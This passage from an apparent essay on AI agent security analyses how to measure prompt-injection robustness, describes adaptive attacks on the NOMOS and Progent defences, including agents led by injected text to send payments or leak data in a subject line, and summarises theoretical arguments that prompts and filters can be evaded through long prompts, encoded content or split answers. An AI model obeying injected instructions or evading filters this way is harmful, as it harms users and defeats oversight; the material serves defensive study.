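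A result of zero is less reassuring than it looks, too. Suppose a system is attacked in 288 independent trials and no attack succeeds. To find the highest success rate $p$ that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence, we look for the value at which a clean result would have had a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{288} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1.0\%$$

Even if no attack succeeds in 288 trials, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

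The 288 runs with NOMOS were not independent trials either. They repeat 144 pairs, which combine the same 16 tasks with the same nine goals. The limit rises to about 2% if each pair counts as one trial, and to about 28% if each goal does. These adjustments are crude, but they show how much the limit depends on what counts as a new attack.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate a system's vulnerability. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt, the same calculation predicts a 99% chance that an attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds within 100 attempts, but Anthropic measured 63%. This is probably because some of the tested scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on the hard ones add little to the success rate.

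Neither calculation covers an adaptive attacker, because both assume that attacks arrive at random from a fixed collection. If $p(a)$ is the chance that attack $a$ succeeds and $D$ is the collection used in the test, the test estimates an average, whereas the attacker looks for the best attack in the whole class $\mathcal{A}$ that is open to him:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\,[\,p(a)\,]}_{\text{what the test measures}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\; p(a)}_{\text{what the attacker wants}}$$

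The average can be zero while the maximum is one if the successful attack isn't in $D$. More trials from the same collection make the estimate of the average more precise but don't bring it closer to the maximum.

This matters even more for deterministic checks. A gate that blocks a call will block it every time if the facts are unchanged, so the 63% doesn't apply to repetitions of that call. But an attacker who finds a gap in the rules can use it every time. Counting clean runs is therefore a poor way to assess the gate. It would be more useful to search the rules for calls that they allow but the requirement forbids, as with the payments to known payees.

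Some of the teams have tried adaptive attacks on their own systems. Yu and colleagues wrote one using knowledge of the NOMOS rules. It never succeeded in 144 runs by AgentDojo's definition, though in seven of them the agent sent injected payments to known payees. The test was fairly mild, because the attack succeeded in 34.7% of runs against the undefended agent, compared with 46.5% for the standard attack, and didn't try to alter the records on which the rules depend.

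Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, with every request for wider permissions approved automatically, and found only marginal increases in attack success. Such tests are better than none, but people who attack their own defence may overlook the same gaps they missed when building it. Neither paper reports a test by an independent team with the time and money to find a way through.

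### Why prompts and filters cannot be fully robust

Two theoretical arguments suggest that better prompts and filters will not completely solve the problem. The first, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023), treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Even if training has made the bad part very unlikely, a prompt can shift the model's predictions towards bad behaviour with each sentence that fits the bad part better than the good one.

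A simplified version of the argument uses Bayes' rule. Let $\alpha$ be the initial weight of the bad part, and suppose that each sentence of the prompt is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely under the bad part as under the good one. After $n$ sentences, the odds of bad behaviour are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\; e^{\beta n}$$

For any $\alpha$ above zero, these odds grow without limit as the prompt gets longer. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta = 1$, 19 sentences are enough to make bad behaviour 99% likely. Training that reduces $\alpha$ by another factor of a thousand adds only seven sentences to that total. Wolf and colleagues also show that a fixed prompt telling the model to behave well gives only limited protection, so a long enough input could still override a developer's carefully written system prompt.

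The theorem assumes that the model behaves like a mixture of two parts that can be distinguished sentence by sentence, that the bad behaviour has some probability to begin with, and that the attacker has room for a long enough prompt. Real models may not behave like such mixtures. The theorem shows that a successful prompt exists, but not that anybody can find it with reasonable effort, so a defence that makes the search harder can still be worthwhile. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter separate from the model.

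Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters also have limits. They define semantic censorship as deciding whether to allow a text based on its meaning. If the text is a program, the filter would sometimes have to determine what the program does, and Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. A capable model can also express prohibited content in a form that the recipient can decode but the filter can't. Finally, several harmless answers can be combined into a harmful one, so a filter that checks each answer separately can classify them all correctly and still fail to prevent harm.

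These results are also about the worst case. Under Rice's theorem, a filter can still be right about most programs, or reject every program it cannot analyse, although that could block many harmless ones. The argument about hidden meaning requires a recipient who can recover the content, which fits someone trying to extract dangerous knowledge better than an office worker reading a misleading summary. The arguments rule out a perfect filter for unrestricted text, but an imperfect one can still be useful. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, greatly reduced successful attacks.

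### Limits on actions

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and restrict what a system can output or access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly recommends a reference monitor between the untrusted model and its tools.

A deterministic check on actions avoids both impossibility arguments because it doesn't need to control the model or interpret unrestricted text. A prompt like those Wolf and colleagues describe might make the model request a \$5,000 transfer every time, but code that enforces the \$100 cap from the earlier example would still block it.

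In exchange, the developer must ensure that the policy expresses the requirement, the checking code works, and every route to the protected action passes through that code. The model may also attack the checker, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the checker must withstand hostile requests, just as an operating system must safely handle requests from a malicious program. The Hugging Face incident showed that these conditions are difficult to meet, but no theorem rules out meeting them for a particular system.

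The reply covers only the part of an action that the code can check. Many tool calls contain free text, and the code can't judge what that text means. NOMOS blocked an attempt to smuggle out private data in the subject line of a payment, but only because the recipient was unknown. It doesn't check subject lines, so the same text would have gone through to a known payee. A developer could replace the free text with a fixed template or stop private data from reaching the payment tool. An agent that writes emails needs free text, so the company has to rely on a model's judgement for the text while code limits who can receive it.
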